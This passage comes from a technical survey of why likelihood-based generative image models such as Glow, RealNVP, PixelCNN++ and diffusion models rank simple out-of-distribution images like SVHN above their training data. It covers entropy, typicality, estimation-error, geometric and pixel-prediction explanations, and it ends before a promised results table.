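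Fine directions also far outnumber coarse ones. Halving an image's width and height leaves a quarter of its pixel values, so about three quarters of the directions describe detail that the smaller version can't hold. Blur affects most of these directions, and the small gains add up.

*Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation* (2022) shows that Gaussian noise raises the expected power at every frequency by the noise variance, so it dominates any frequency where the image's own power is lower. A viewer sees almost no change because the broad shapes are much stronger than the noise, but a model's density depends on how large the noise in each direction is compared with the small variation normally found there. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the falling spectrum of natural images explains their results on CIFAR-10-C, and add that blurring any unnatural image enough should give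 it a high likelihood.

A Gaussian with the right spectrum explains only part of the behaviour. Under this model, removing detail raises log-density by at most 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits, per direction. But in the 2018 experiments with Glow, SVHN's advantage over CIFAR-10 test images was 1.075 bits per dimension, and a plain grey square's was almost 2.9. Real detail is sparse: most of it is close to zero, with a few large values at edges. A Laplace distribution has this shape, with a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, so removing detail raises log-density more, by 1 nat per direction. Guth and colleagues found that images with sparser detail have higher density. Sparsity may also explain the cartoons, which lack texture but keep sharp outlines, whereas a purely Gaussian model would blur both.

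A Gaussian model should give a blend of two photographs higher density than the originals, by 0.25 nats per direction, because averaging two independent draws halves the variance in every direction. Fetaya and colleagues reported that blended CIFAR-10 images do get higher likelihood than the originals. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on 500 pairs with their diffusion model, which generally gave the blend lower density than the two photographs in it. The same model gives a blurred photograph higher density than the sharp original.

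## Why an accurate model can still rank simple images first

In the Gaussian example, the model described its images exactly but still gave smoothed images higher density. Likelihood inversion can therefore occur even when the model is accurate. The average log-density of a set of images depends on how well the model fits the set and how varied the set is. For a simple set, low variety can raise this average more than poor fit lowers it.

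### Fit and entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, derive this from the formula behind maximum likelihood. Let P be the source of the training images, Q an OOD source and p the model's density. Writing H(P) for the entropy of P and rearranging the definition of the KL divergence gives

E_P[log p] = −KL(P‖p) − H(P).

This step holds for any source, including one the model has never seen:

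E_Q[log p] = −KL(Q‖p) − H(Q).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P).

The left side is negative when the OOD images have the higher average log-density. For a perfect model, KL(P‖p) is zero, so inversion occurs when H(P) − H(Q) is larger than KL(Q‖p). If Q has the higher entropy, inversion can't occur on average under a perfect model. This fits the experiments, where SVHN ranks above CIFAR-10 under a model trained on CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-10 does not rank above SVHN under a model trained on SVHN.

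A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions provides a check. Let the model equal P exactly, with variance 1 in every direction, and let Q be a Gaussian with the same mean and variance s² = 0.25. Per dimension, in nats:

KL(Q‖p) = ½(s² − 1 − ln s²) = 0.318

H(Q) − H(P) = ½ ln s² = −0.693

The sum is −0.375 nats (−0.54 bits) per dimension, so the OOD source has the higher average log-density. Calculating the gap directly gives the same result, because the log-density is −x²/2 per dimension plus a constant, and x² averages 1 under P and 0.25 under Q. Over the whole image, the gap is 1,152 nats, a factor of about 10^500 in density. If the two sources swap roles, both terms are positive (0.807 and 0.693), and the familiar images average 1.5 nats per dimension higher.

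OOD images can have a higher average log-density than familiar images without having the higher density in most pairs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often they do. If the log-density of a random OOD image minus that of a random familiar one has mean μ > 0 and variance σ², the OOD image has the higher density with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². In the Gaussian example, μ is 1,152 and σ² is 1,632, so this probability is at least 99.8%.

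The entropies of real image sets are unknown. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the terms of their identity, and they note that entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Published likelihoods set some limits, because a model's average bits per dimension cannot be lower than the entropy of the images. The Glow model trained on SVHN scored 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN, so the entropy of SVHN is at most 2.057. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 scored 2.389 on SVHN, so its KL(Q‖p) is at least 0.332 bits per dimension.

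The same reasoning shows that the 2018 model was far from perfect. It scored 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images, which Shen and colleagues later compressed to 2.57. Its KL(P‖p) was therefore at least 0.89, so poor fit could in principle explain much of the 1.075-bit gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The inversion persists in later, more accurate models, which is better evidence that entropy plays a role.

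### The typical set

A model may never generate the inputs to which it gives the highest density. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that this is why a model trained on CIFAR-10 can give higher density to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images without generating images of house numbers.

In a standard Gaussian, density is highest at the origin. A random draw's squared distance from the origin is a sum of 3,072 terms that average 1 each, so nearly every draw's distance is within about 3 units of √3,072 ≈ 55.4. The origin has about e^1,536 times the density of a typical draw, but the region around it is so small that it holds almost no probability. Draws from the OOD source with variance 0.25 lie about 27.7 units from the origin, where the density is higher than at 55.4 but the model's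 own samples almost never fall.

If the Gaussian's mean is a uniform grey image, that image has the highest density, yet no sample resembles it. Nalisnick and colleagues point to a similar case in their earlier experiments. An all-black image had the highest density of all the inputs they tested on a model trained on FashionMNIST, but they never saw the model generate one.

For high-dimensional images, the typical set contains the inputs whose negative log-density per dimension is within a small margin of the distribution's entropy per dimension. When an image has many roughly independent parts, this set holds nearly all the probability. A typicality test rejects inputs outside the set, including those with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density. According to Nalisnick and colleagues, Choi and colleagues had also considered typicality but decided it was not a crucial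 factor.

*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) examines whether the failures come from this mismatch between density and probability or from badly calibrated models. Some energy-based models do give the usual OOD images lower density, but the paper's experiments indicate that their densities away from the training data can be inaccurate, so a correct ranking does not prove that the density is correct.

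### The case for estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the models assign these images the wrong density. Their main objection to the typical-set explanation is that it requires house numbers to lie within the support of the true CIFAR-10 distribution, the set of inputs where its density is non-zero. They find this implausible because they would not expect to draw a house number from that distribution even with infinitely many samples. If the true density of house numbers is zero, a perfect model would detect every one of them.

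They also object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If a coin has a 75% chance of heads, the most probable long sequence of flips is all heads, but it is not typical, because typical sequences have about 75% heads. Replacing one typical sequence in the set with the all-heads sequence keeps the set the same size and makes it slightly more probable, so small size and high probability do not single out the typical set.

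A tiny estimation error can be enough to rank OOD images above familiar ones. Suppose the familiar source produces a million different images with equal probability, and the OOD source produces 100 others. A model that assigns a total probability of 0.0001 to the OOD images, spread evenly, gives each of them slightly more probability than each familiar image. Its average negative log-likelihood on familiar images rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8156 nats, and one in 10,000 of the model's samples is an OOD image.

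The entropy identity extends this example to real image sizes. Suppose a model is a mixture that gives weight w to Q and the rest to P, and the two do not overlap. Then KL(Q‖p) is −log w, while KL(P‖p) is approximately w. If Q has 1 bit per dimension less entropy than P, or 3,072 bits less per image, then even with w = 2^−1,000 the average log-density is 2,072 bits higher on OOD images from Q than on images from P. No test of likelihood or sample quality would reveal the error. The Glow results fit this pattern. The CIFAR-10 model uses 0.332 more bits per dimension than the SVHN model to encode SVHN, or about 1,020 more bits per image. A mixture that gave the SVHN model a weight of 2^−1,020 would use the same number of extra bits.

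The entropy and estimation-error explanations disagree about whether the true density of a house-number image is zero, but both work best when the OOD images occupy a much smaller volume than the familiar ones.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a PixelCNN++ to give specific out-of-distribution images low density, and its likelihood on familiar images stayed high. The network can therefore represent a model without this particular failure, although ordinary training does not produce one.

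Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, object that a better fit may not be enough. They found that a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave notably lower density to its own samples than to MNIST digits. A flow is by definition a perfect model of its own samples, so KL(P‖p) is zero in this comparison. A model can therefore fit the familiar images perfectly and still give unfamiliar ones higher density. This does not show that the true distribution of clothing pictures would rank digits first, because the flow's density already includes any probability that the flow misplaced in training.

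Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the supports are separate, because even the slightest Gaussian noise makes a density non-zero everywhere. But a non-zero density can still be extremely low. Suppose the nearest possible CIFAR-10 photograph differs from a house number by 0.1 in every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, that photograph's contribution to the density at the house number is about 153,600 nats below its peak. The entropies of two sets of 8-bit colour images of this size can differ by at most about 17,000 nats. Slight noise therefore makes KL(Q‖p) finite, but it need not make the true density of house numbers high.

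Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept part of the case for estimation error. If SVHN and the training data had separate supports and the model were perfect, KL(Q‖p) would be infinite and the average log-density of SVHN would be minus infinity. They take the high density that real models give SVHN as a sign that poor fit may be part of the problem.

### Densities under a change of coordinates

The argument of Le Lan and Dinh applies even to a perfect model whose density is positive everywhere. They start from the principle that whether an input is anomalous should not depend on how a computer represents it. An invertible change of coordinates f keeps all the information about an input, but it changes the density to

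p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det(∂f/∂x)|.

One such change replaces each coordinate with its cumulative probability given the coordinates before it. The data then fill a unit cube evenly and every point has density 1, so a density threshold cannot distinguish inputs from one another, and a typicality test accepts them all.

Other changes of coordinates can produce any desired order. For any continuous target density s(x) that stays above some positive number, stretching the last coordinate at the rate p(x)/s(x) makes the density in the new coordinates exactly s(x). The order can still change even if the new coordinates must have a familiar distribution, such as a standard Gaussian. In two or more dimensions, some invertible map leaves the overall distribution unchanged but exchanges the densities of two chosen points.

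Le Lan and Dinh illustrate the problem with a picture of 15,625 pixels. Nearly all are shades of black spread over a colour volume of 1,000 units. About one in a thousand is white, and all the white pixels lie within a single unit of volume. Black and white pixels therefore have the same density, about 0.001. One pixel in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, with density 0.0001. A person would pick out the white pixels as the anomalies, but a perfect density model gives the lowest density to the dark grey ones.

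In the entropy identity, only the entropy difference depends on the coordinates. A KL divergence stays the same because a change of coordinates divides both of its densities by the same factor at each point. A set of images with low entropy in pixel values might not have low entropy in another representation.

The ratio of two densities also stays the same under a change of coordinates. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add that subtracting a second model's log-density cancels H(Q) on average, which may explain why likelihood ratios and complexity corrections help. But choosing the second density still requires an assumption about what anomalies look like.

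Zhang and colleagues reply that points of zero density keep zero density in any coordinates. If images of house numbers lie outside the support of CIFAR-10, no change of coordinates can give them higher density than CIFAR-10 photographs under a perfect model. The coordinate argument shows that a perfect density model is not enough to define an anomaly, but it gives no reason to expect high density for simple images in particular.

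### Pixel variance

In their 2018 study, Nalisnick and colleagues looked for an explanation specific enough to predict which image set would rank higher. They approximated the log-density around an average image with a second-order Taylor expansion. If P and Q have the same mean, the first-order terms cancel, which leaves

E_Q[log p] − E_P[log p] ≈ ½ Tr[C(Σ_Q − Σ_P)].

Here C is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at the mean, Σ_P and Σ_Q are the covariance matrices of the two sources, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension, the right side is half the curvature times the difference in variance. Curvature is negative around a peak, so the source with less variance has the higher average log-density. For the standard Gaussian, the curvature is −1 and the variance difference is −0.75, which again gives 0.375 nats. This result is exact because a Gaussian log-density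 is quadratic.

Nalisnick and colleagues applied the formula to the version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. In their derivation, each colour channel has a single curvature that is never positive, whatever the trained parameters. The prediction then depends only on the pixel variances, summed here over all positions in the image:

| Colour channel | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
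| First | 49.6 | 61.9 |
| Second | 52.7 | 59.2 |
| Third | 53.6 | 68.1 |

Nalisnick and colleagues say that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. SVHN has the lower variance in every channel, so the formula predicts higher density for SVHN in any such model. This is consistent with the finding that longer training and model averaging did not close the gap. The formula also predicts that a model trained on ImageNet, which has the highest variance of these colour sets, will give higher density to SVHN and to the two CIFAR sets, as Glow did.

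Researchers tested the idea by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which lowers contrast and variance. This raised the density of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. The result supports the prediction, but it can't isolate pixel variance as the cause, because lowering contrast shrinks both coarse structure and fine detail.

A faint-noise test by Lu and colleagues distinguishes between the competing explanations. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0064 reversed the density ranking of SVHN and CIFAR-10 but closed only about 0.3% of the gap in their pixel variance. If pixel variance explained the ranking, so small a shift should have barely changed the density.

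The test rules out the simplification that gives every direction in a colour channel the same curvature, but not the full formula, which lets the density curve more sharply along fine directions. Ordinary Glow also has a volume term that varies between images. Lu and colleagues found that the density of CIFAR-10 test images had a rank correlation of 0.9975 with that term, but only 0.588 with the latent term, the part of the density that the 2018 prediction relies on.

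Entropy copes better with faint noise. Kim and Yoon prove that after Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to Q, the average log-density of the familiar images exceeds that of the noisy OOD images by at least

(D/2) log(e^(2H(Q)/D) + 2πeσ²) − H(P) − KL(P‖p).

The last two terms add up to the model's average log-density on familiar images, which is easy to measure. For the 2018 Glow model, it is equivalent to 3.464 bits per dimension. Noise alone has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πeσ²) bits per dimension, with σ in brightness steps, and no model can encode noisy images in fewer bits on average. The noise entropy reaches 3.464 when σ is about 2.7 steps, or 0.0104 on a scale from 0 to 1. Above that level, noisy SVHN house numbers must have lower average log-density than CIFAR-10 photographs, whatever the entropy of SVHN itself. In Kim and Yoon's experiment, the AUROC came close to 1 once σ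 passed about 0.01.

Lu and colleagues tested weaker noise, with an entropy of about 2.76 bits per dimension. The bound does not guarantee a reversal at that level. However, it omits KL(Q‖p), which measures how poorly the model fits the noisy images, and a poor fit can produce the reversal with less noise than the bound requires.

### Images with few directions of variation

Kamkari and colleagues give a geometric explanation that uses dimension instead of entropy. They start from the manifold hypothesis, the idea that natural images lie near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the space of pixel values. The local intrinsic dimension at an image is the number of independent directions in which the image can change while staying on the surface. For example, a point on a circle drawn on paper has local intrinsic dimension 1, although the paper has two dimensions.

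Kamkari and colleagues explain the inversion with a model in three dimensions made of two Gaussians far apart. The familiar one is shaped like a flat disc, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The OOD one is shaped like a needle, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The needle has only a tiny share δ of the probability. At the centres,

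density of needle / density of disc ≈ δσ/ε.

With σ = 1, ε = 10^−6 and δ = 10^−3, the needle's density is 1,000 times higher, but only one sample in 1,000 comes from it. Each further dimension that the OOD data lack multiplies this density ratio by σ/ε. If they lack 100 dimensions and σ/ε is 100, the factor is 10^200, so the density at the OOD centre is still 10^50 times higher when only a 10^−150 share of samples is OOD.

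The geometry also explains why the inversion occurs in only one direction. If the OOD data had more dimensions than the familiar data, high density over them would add up to a large share of the probability, and the model would often generate such images.

Kamkari and colleagues tested the explanation by estimating the local dimension that a trained model gives to each input. In a flow, they counted the directions in latent space along which a small step noticeably changes the image. In a diffusion model, they made several slightly noisy copies of the image and computed the score at each one. These scores point back towards the surface, so subtracting the number of directions they span from the total number of dimensions gives the surface's dimension. The detector accepts an input only if both its density and its estimated dimension are high. The table gives AUROC values.

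| Training set | OOD set | Flow, density only | Flow, density and dimension | Diffusion, density only | Diffusion, density and dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

These results suggest that the models contain the information needed to detect house numbers, even though density alone ranks them the wrong way. The improvement for faces is much smaller. The figures for the combined detector are also somewhat optimistic, because they use the best pair of thresholds at each false-alarm rate, and choosing those pairs requires OOD examples.

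The explanation shows that a model can place a thin spike of density on house numbers without generating them, but not why training would put one there. To explain the training, Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier work on the local pixel patterns that flows learn.

### Density without limit

Thin surfaces also cause a problem for maximum likelihood. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) explains that a low-dimensional surface is "infinitely thin" in the full space, so a model's density can grow without limit along all of it.

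Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models*, give an example in which the data take only two values, −1 with probability 0.3 and +1 with probability 0.7. The model places a narrow Gaussian on each value. Giving the Gaussians the wrong weights, 0.8 and 0.2, lowers the model's average log-density by 0.58 nats, but halving their widths raises it by 0.69 nats. Because the widths can keep shrinking, a model with the wrong weights can reach an arbitrarily high likelihood.

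If the surface has d dimensions in a space of D, halving the thickness of the model's density around it doubles the density once for each of the D − d missing directions. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues used d = 20 for their image models, which is close to published estimates for these image sets. For a CIFAR-10 image (D = 3,072), halving the thickness would then add 3,052 bits to the log-density, almost 1 bit per dimension, without improving the model's estimate of which photographs are common.

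"Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models" proves that for any smooth distribution on the surface where the data lie, even a wrong one, some sequence of models approaches that distribution while the models' density grows to infinity on the surface and falls to zero away from it. The paper calls this manifold overfitting, because the model learns where the data lie but not how often each kind occurs. More data does not prevent it. Held-out images do not reveal it, because they lie on the same surface and also receive high density.

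If the data lie exactly on the surface, the KL divergence from the data to any ordinary density is infinite, so raising the likelihood no longer lowers the divergence. The entropy identity also does not apply directly.

Adding Gaussian noise of a fixed standard deviation σ to the data removes the divergence. The noise spreads the data in every direction, so the noisy data have a true density, which never exceeds (2πσ²)^(−D/2). Their average log-density under any model cannot exceed −(D/2) log(2πeσ²). Maximum likelihood then has a finite optimum, which the model reaches when it matches the distribution of the noisy data. Dequantization does the same for digital images.

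A bounded density can still have very sharp peaks that are hard to learn. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues trained VAEs on FashionMNIST with and without added Gaussian noise and compared their FID, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones (lower is better). The FID was 179.1 without noise and 183.4 with it. Compressing the images and then fitting a flow to the compressed codes lowered the FID to 73.0. They found that noise did help an autoregressive model, but warned that some of their FID values are unreliable.

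Removing the divergence does not by itself correct the ranking. Suppose we add noise of variance τ² to both the training data of the Gaussian model with variance 1 and the OOD source with variance 0.25. After retraining, the OOD source still has the higher average log-density under the model, by 0.375/(1 + τ²) nats per dimension, so more noise narrows the gap but never reverses the ranking.

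## How learning pixel patterns favours simple images

Entropy and geometry explain how house numbers can have high density under a model that almost never generates them, but not why a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gives them even a tiny share of the probability. One explanation is that image models mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate. Those relations hold in almost any picture, and simple pictures follow them most closely.

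### How little the objective settles

Theis and colleagues describe a mixture that produces white noise 99% of the time, yet assigns a photograph a log-density at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, below that of the model supplying the other 1% of samples. The same bound holds whatever produces the 99%. If that component reproduced training images instead of noise, nearly all the samples would look real, and the log-density of new images would still fall by no more than 4.6 nats.

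Huang, Makhzani and colleagues (2020) built such a mixture from a real network in *Evaluating Lossy Compression Rates of Deep Generative Models*. They took a VAE trained on MNIST and replaced most of its distribution of codes with a much wider Gaussian. The model then produced garbage most of the time, but its likelihood barely changed. The damage showed up in a test of lossy compression, which measures how many bits a model needs to reproduce an image to within a given error. The damaged model did as well as the original when given many bits, but much worse when given few.

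Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) prove in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that, for any bounded density and any finite set of OOD images, there is a second density that agrees with the first on every training image but is as high as you like on the OOD images. The two densities therefore have the same training likelihood. The construction places a ball around each training image, small enough that the balls together hold less than half the probability. It keeps the density inside these balls unchanged and moves the remaining probability into tiny balls around the OOD images.

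The proof covers only training images, so a test on new photographs could reveal this particular model's flaw. A mixture can assign density to OOD images almost as freely and still score nearly as well as the original model on new photographs. Moving half of a model's probability to OOD images lowers each photograph's log-likelihood by at most one bit, or 0.0003 bits per dimension.

Because so many solutions score almost equally well, which one training reaches depends on the model's inductive bias, meaning the preferences built into its architecture and training procedure. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that this bias matters more for OOD detection than the maximum-likelihood objective.

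### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

RealNVP and Glow consist mainly of coupling layers, which copy a visible part v of their input and use it to change the hidden part h to

(h + t(v)) · exp(s(v)).

Here t is the shift and s is the log-scale. Larger log-scales raise the volume term, so training favours them. But a large s also magnifies h + t(v), which pushes the latent point away from the centre of the Gaussian and lowers the latent term. The layer can use a large scale without greatly lowering the latent term only if h + t(v) is close to zero, so −t(v) must accurately predict the hidden pixels.

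A single pixel value shows how much accuracy is worth. Suppose the layer's output goes straight to the Gaussian and the prediction is off by e. The contribution to the log-density is

s − ½ e² exp(2s) − ½ log(2π).

The contribution is largest when s = −log e, where it equals −log e plus a constant. Halving the error therefore adds log 2 nats, or one bit, per pixel value. In this simplified picture, SVHN's advantage of 1.075 bits per dimension over CIFAR-10 corresponds to prediction errors slightly less than half as large as CIFAR-10's.

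The usual masks make hidden pixels easy to predict. A checkerboard mask hides every other pixel, so each hidden pixel has visible neighbours on all sides. RealNVP and Glow also use masks that hide whole channels, but they first rearrange the image so that neighbouring pixels are in different channels. The network therefore still predicts each hidden pixel from those next to it. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in pictures of street signs as much as in pictures of dogs.

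Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the shifts and scales inside a small RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST. The model predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well, despite never having trained on digits. The scales were largest in backgrounds and wide patches of one colour, where a pixel surrounded by black pixels, for example, is almost certainly black. A RealNVP trained on ImageNet was similarly accurate on celebrity faces in its first layers, and it gave both CelebA and SVHN images higher density than ImageNet images.

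The same calculation applies to blur and noise. Blur makes each pixel easier to predict by bringing it closer to its neighbours. Independent noise can't be predicted from the neighbours, so if the scale stays at 1/e, noise with standard deviation σ in the hidden pixel lowers the log-likelihood by σ²/(2e²) nats on average. This is the same formula as for a fine direction in the earlier Gaussian example. The drop is largest for smooth images because they have the smallest e, which fits the finding that faint noise removes SVHN's advantage.

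Besides using neighbouring pixels, a flow can make accurate predictions by passing information between its layers. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a flow trained on FashionMNIST, using masks that hide the top or bottom half of the image in turn. The first layer predicted the bottom half of a digit poorly from the top half, but the second and third layers' predictions were almost perfect. A network trained on clothing could not work out half of a digit from the other half, so the first layer must have encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, where the second layer could use it. Kirichenko and colleagues call this co-adaptation. It works on unfamiliar images because the layers pass on pixel values regardless of what the image shows.

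These flows do learn something about the subject of their training images. Kirichenko and colleagues used a flow trained on CelebA faces to encode other images, then resampled the latent values for a central square of 10 × 10 pixels. The flow filled the square with a face and left the surroundings almost unchanged, even in images of house numbers. But what the flow has learned about faces evidently contributes too little to the density to outweigh the effect of how predictable the pixels are.

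### Making the prediction harder

If easy prediction causes the inversion, making it harder should weaken the inversion. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this in RealNVP in two ways.

They first changed the masks, keeping the network size fixed. Hiding half the image removes most of the neighbouring pixels but still allows co-adaptation. A "cycle" mask divides the image into quadrants and updates each from the previous one, so information about a quadrant has to pass through several layers before it can help predict that quadrant.

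The second change was a bottleneck in the networks that compute s and t, which limits their internal representation to as few as 10 numbers for FashionMNIST and 30 for CelebA. With so few numbers, the networks can't copy pixel values from input to output.

| Version of RealNVP | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CelebA against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard mask | MNIST higher | SVHN higher |
| Half-image mask | MNIST higher on average, but less clearly | SVHN higher on average, but less clearly |
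| Cycle mask | FashionMNIST higher on average | SVHN slightly higher |
| Narrow bottleneck | FashionMNIST much higher | SVHN slightly higher |

Narrowing the bottleneck in models trained on FashionMNIST lowered the density of digits but left the density of clothing unchanged. A model that gives digits higher density than clothing therefore scores almost the same on the training objective as one that doesn't, which fits the mixture argument.

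The results for colour images are less encouraging, since SVHN still received slightly higher density than faces after every change to the layers. Either the models still did some local prediction, or something else also favours SVHN. An obvious candidate is SVHN's lower entropy, which changing the layers does not affect.

### Features shared by natural images

PixelCNN has no coupling layers but shows the same inversion, so coupling layers can't be the whole explanation. *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* (Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general one. Edges, smooth patches and simple textures have similar statistics in any set of natural pictures, and convolutional networks learn these local statistics readily because they apply the same small filters across the whole image. If these local features dominate the likelihood, two models trained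 on pictures of different subjects should rank images similarly.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained separate RealNVP models on CIFAR-10, CelebA and SVHN, and all three gave SVHN the highest density, which fits this account.

Shared features would also explain why a model trained on photographs fits images of house numbers nearly as well as a model trained on house numbers does, which the entropy identity does not explain. If most of the bits describe local detail that both kinds of image share, the difference in fit between the two models should be small.

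The account also explains why the inversion depends on which dataset the model is trained on. A model trained on SVHN learns much the same local patterns as one trained on CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-10 photographs have more detail that local patterns don't predict, so they still receive the lower density.

### The latent and volume terms

A flow's log-density is the sum of its latent and volume terms. Nalisnick and colleagues compared the two terms for the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 to see which was higher for unfamiliar images. The latent term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, roughly as hoped. The volume term was clearly higher for SVHN, by more than enough to give SVHN the higher total log-density.

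That fits the account of coupling layers, since the volume term is largely the sum of the log-scales, which are large where pixels are easy to predict. Removing the volume term's influence, the simple repair this suggests, is not enough, because the inversion also occurs in constant-volume Glow. That model's coupling layers shift the hidden pixels but never rescale them, and its 1 × 1 convolutions, which mix the colour channels, change the volume by the same amount for every image.

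Without scaling, prediction errors affect the Gaussian density term instead of the volume term. An accurately predicted pixel gives a latent value near zero, so an image full of such pixels lies closer to the centre of the Gaussian, where density is higher. In ordinary Glow, the network can enlarge the small errors of a smooth image until they look like typical Gaussian noise, and the gain in likelihood then appears in the volume term. The inversion therefore comes from the small prediction errors, even when the advantage appears in the volume term.

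Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, tested how both terms respond to detail in five kinds of flow. These were Glow, constant-volume Glow, ResFlow, the related iResNet, and IDF, a flow on whole numbers whose volume term is zero. They made 1,024 CIFAR-10 test images simpler by averaging blocks of pixels, or more complex by adding small patches of weak noise. They also averaged random noise images over blocks of different sizes, the largest of which left a single flat colour. They measured complexity by the length of the compressed JPEG2000 file.

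The latent term rose as complexity fell in all five flows, and the volume term also rose in the three flows where it can vary. The latent term was least sensitive to complexity in ordinary Glow and most sensitive in the two fixed-volume flows, as one would expect if complexity acts through the volume term wherever the architecture allows it. PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, responded to complexity much like the fixed-volume flows.

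Osada and colleagues propose an inequality to explain this:

(ε²/L²) · (1 − P(B)) ≤ C₁ exp(C(x)).

Here C(x) is the image's complexity, B is a ball of radius ε around its latent point, P(B) is the probability in that ball, L is an upper bound on how strongly the flow stretches space nearby, and C₁ is a constant. A simple image makes the right side small, so either L or P(B) must be large. A large L allows a large volume term. Osada and colleagues take a large P(B) to mean that the latent point is near the centre of the Gaussian.

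The measurements are more convincing than this last step. In 3,072 dimensions, even a ball of radius 50 around the centre of a standard Gaussian contains less than a billionth of the probability. For the small balls in the argument, 1 − P(B) is almost 1 wherever the latent point lies, so the inequality constrains L but can't explain why simple images move towards the centre. The derivation also relies partly on empirical evidence from images generated by trained Glow models.

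Osada and colleagues' work does clarify why the latent term fails to identify SVHN. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 puts both new CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN's house numbers about as far from the centre of the Gaussian as typical draws from it. A typicality test on this distance had an AUROC of 0.479 for SVHN, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.895 for CelebA. The researchers suggest that unfamiliarity pushes house numbers outwards while simplicity pulls them inwards, and that the two effects happen to cancel. That is possible, but nobody can observe how far out a house number would lie if it were more complex. The test does catch flat-coloured images, which lie much closer to the centre than typical draws.

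### The same ranking across different models

Lu and colleagues argue that the inversion between image sets is the most visible part of a broader pattern. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several very different networks, including some not designed to provide a density, and compared the rankings.

This required two ways of estimating density:

- **Jacobian-based estimates** extend the change-of-variables formula to any network that turns an image into a list of features. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, and its singular values measure how much the network stretches small changes in different directions. The estimate adds the logarithms of the non-zero singular values to the log-density of the features under a simple distribution such as a Gaussian. For a flow, the result is the exact density. For other networks, it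 need not integrate to one.
- **Autoregressive estimates** multiply the predicted probabilities of successive pixels or tokens. PixelCNN++ provides these directly, as does iGPT, a version of the GPT language model trained on images.

With the Jacobian method, Lu and colleagues could include I-JEPA and DINOv2, which learn features from unlabelled images but do not generate any. They also used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. They compared image rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Two of the rankings came from simple measures rather than models, namely JPEG file size and the average difference between neighbouring pixels. In the table, positive values for these two measures mean that simpler images tend to have higher density.

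| Compared with | I-JEPA | Diffusion | PixelCNN++ | iGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG size | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Differences between neighbouring pixels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Diffusion | 0.46 | – | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| iGPT | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.75 | – |
| DINOv2 | 0.42 | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.02 |

The diffusion model and PixelCNN++ agree closely even though they learned from different image sets and represent images and compute density differently. This agreement would be expected if both rely on local features that all natural images share.

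DINOv2 is the exception. Lu and colleagues attribute this to enlarging the 32 × 32 images to the much higher resolution that DINOv2 expects, combined with a bias of the network itself. Enlargement can't be the only reason, because they also enlarged the images for I-JEPA and the diffusion model. DINOv2 was not an exception on ImageNet pictures of eagles, which did not need such drastic enlargement. On those pictures, the rankings from DINOv2, I-JEPA and the diffusion model correlated with one another at 0.54 to 0.57 and with JPEG size at 0.51 to 0.66.

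For Glow, the ranking came almost entirely from the volume term, with a correlation of 0.9975. Lu and colleagues suggest that the latent term varies little because nearly all latent points lie in a thin shell around the centre, whereas the volume term has no such constraint. They don't claim that this holds for every model, and constant-volume Glow is a counterexample.

### Retraining on the most complex images

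Lu and colleagues tested whether simple images rank first merely because the training set contains many of them. They retrained iGPT, PixelCNN++ and Glow on only the 10% of CIFAR-10 training images with the lowest density, which are the most complex. They then trained each model on just the single least likely image, which was the same for all the original models.

The table gives the correlation between each new model's ranking of the test images and the original model's ranking. Where two values are listed, they come from widely separated points in training.

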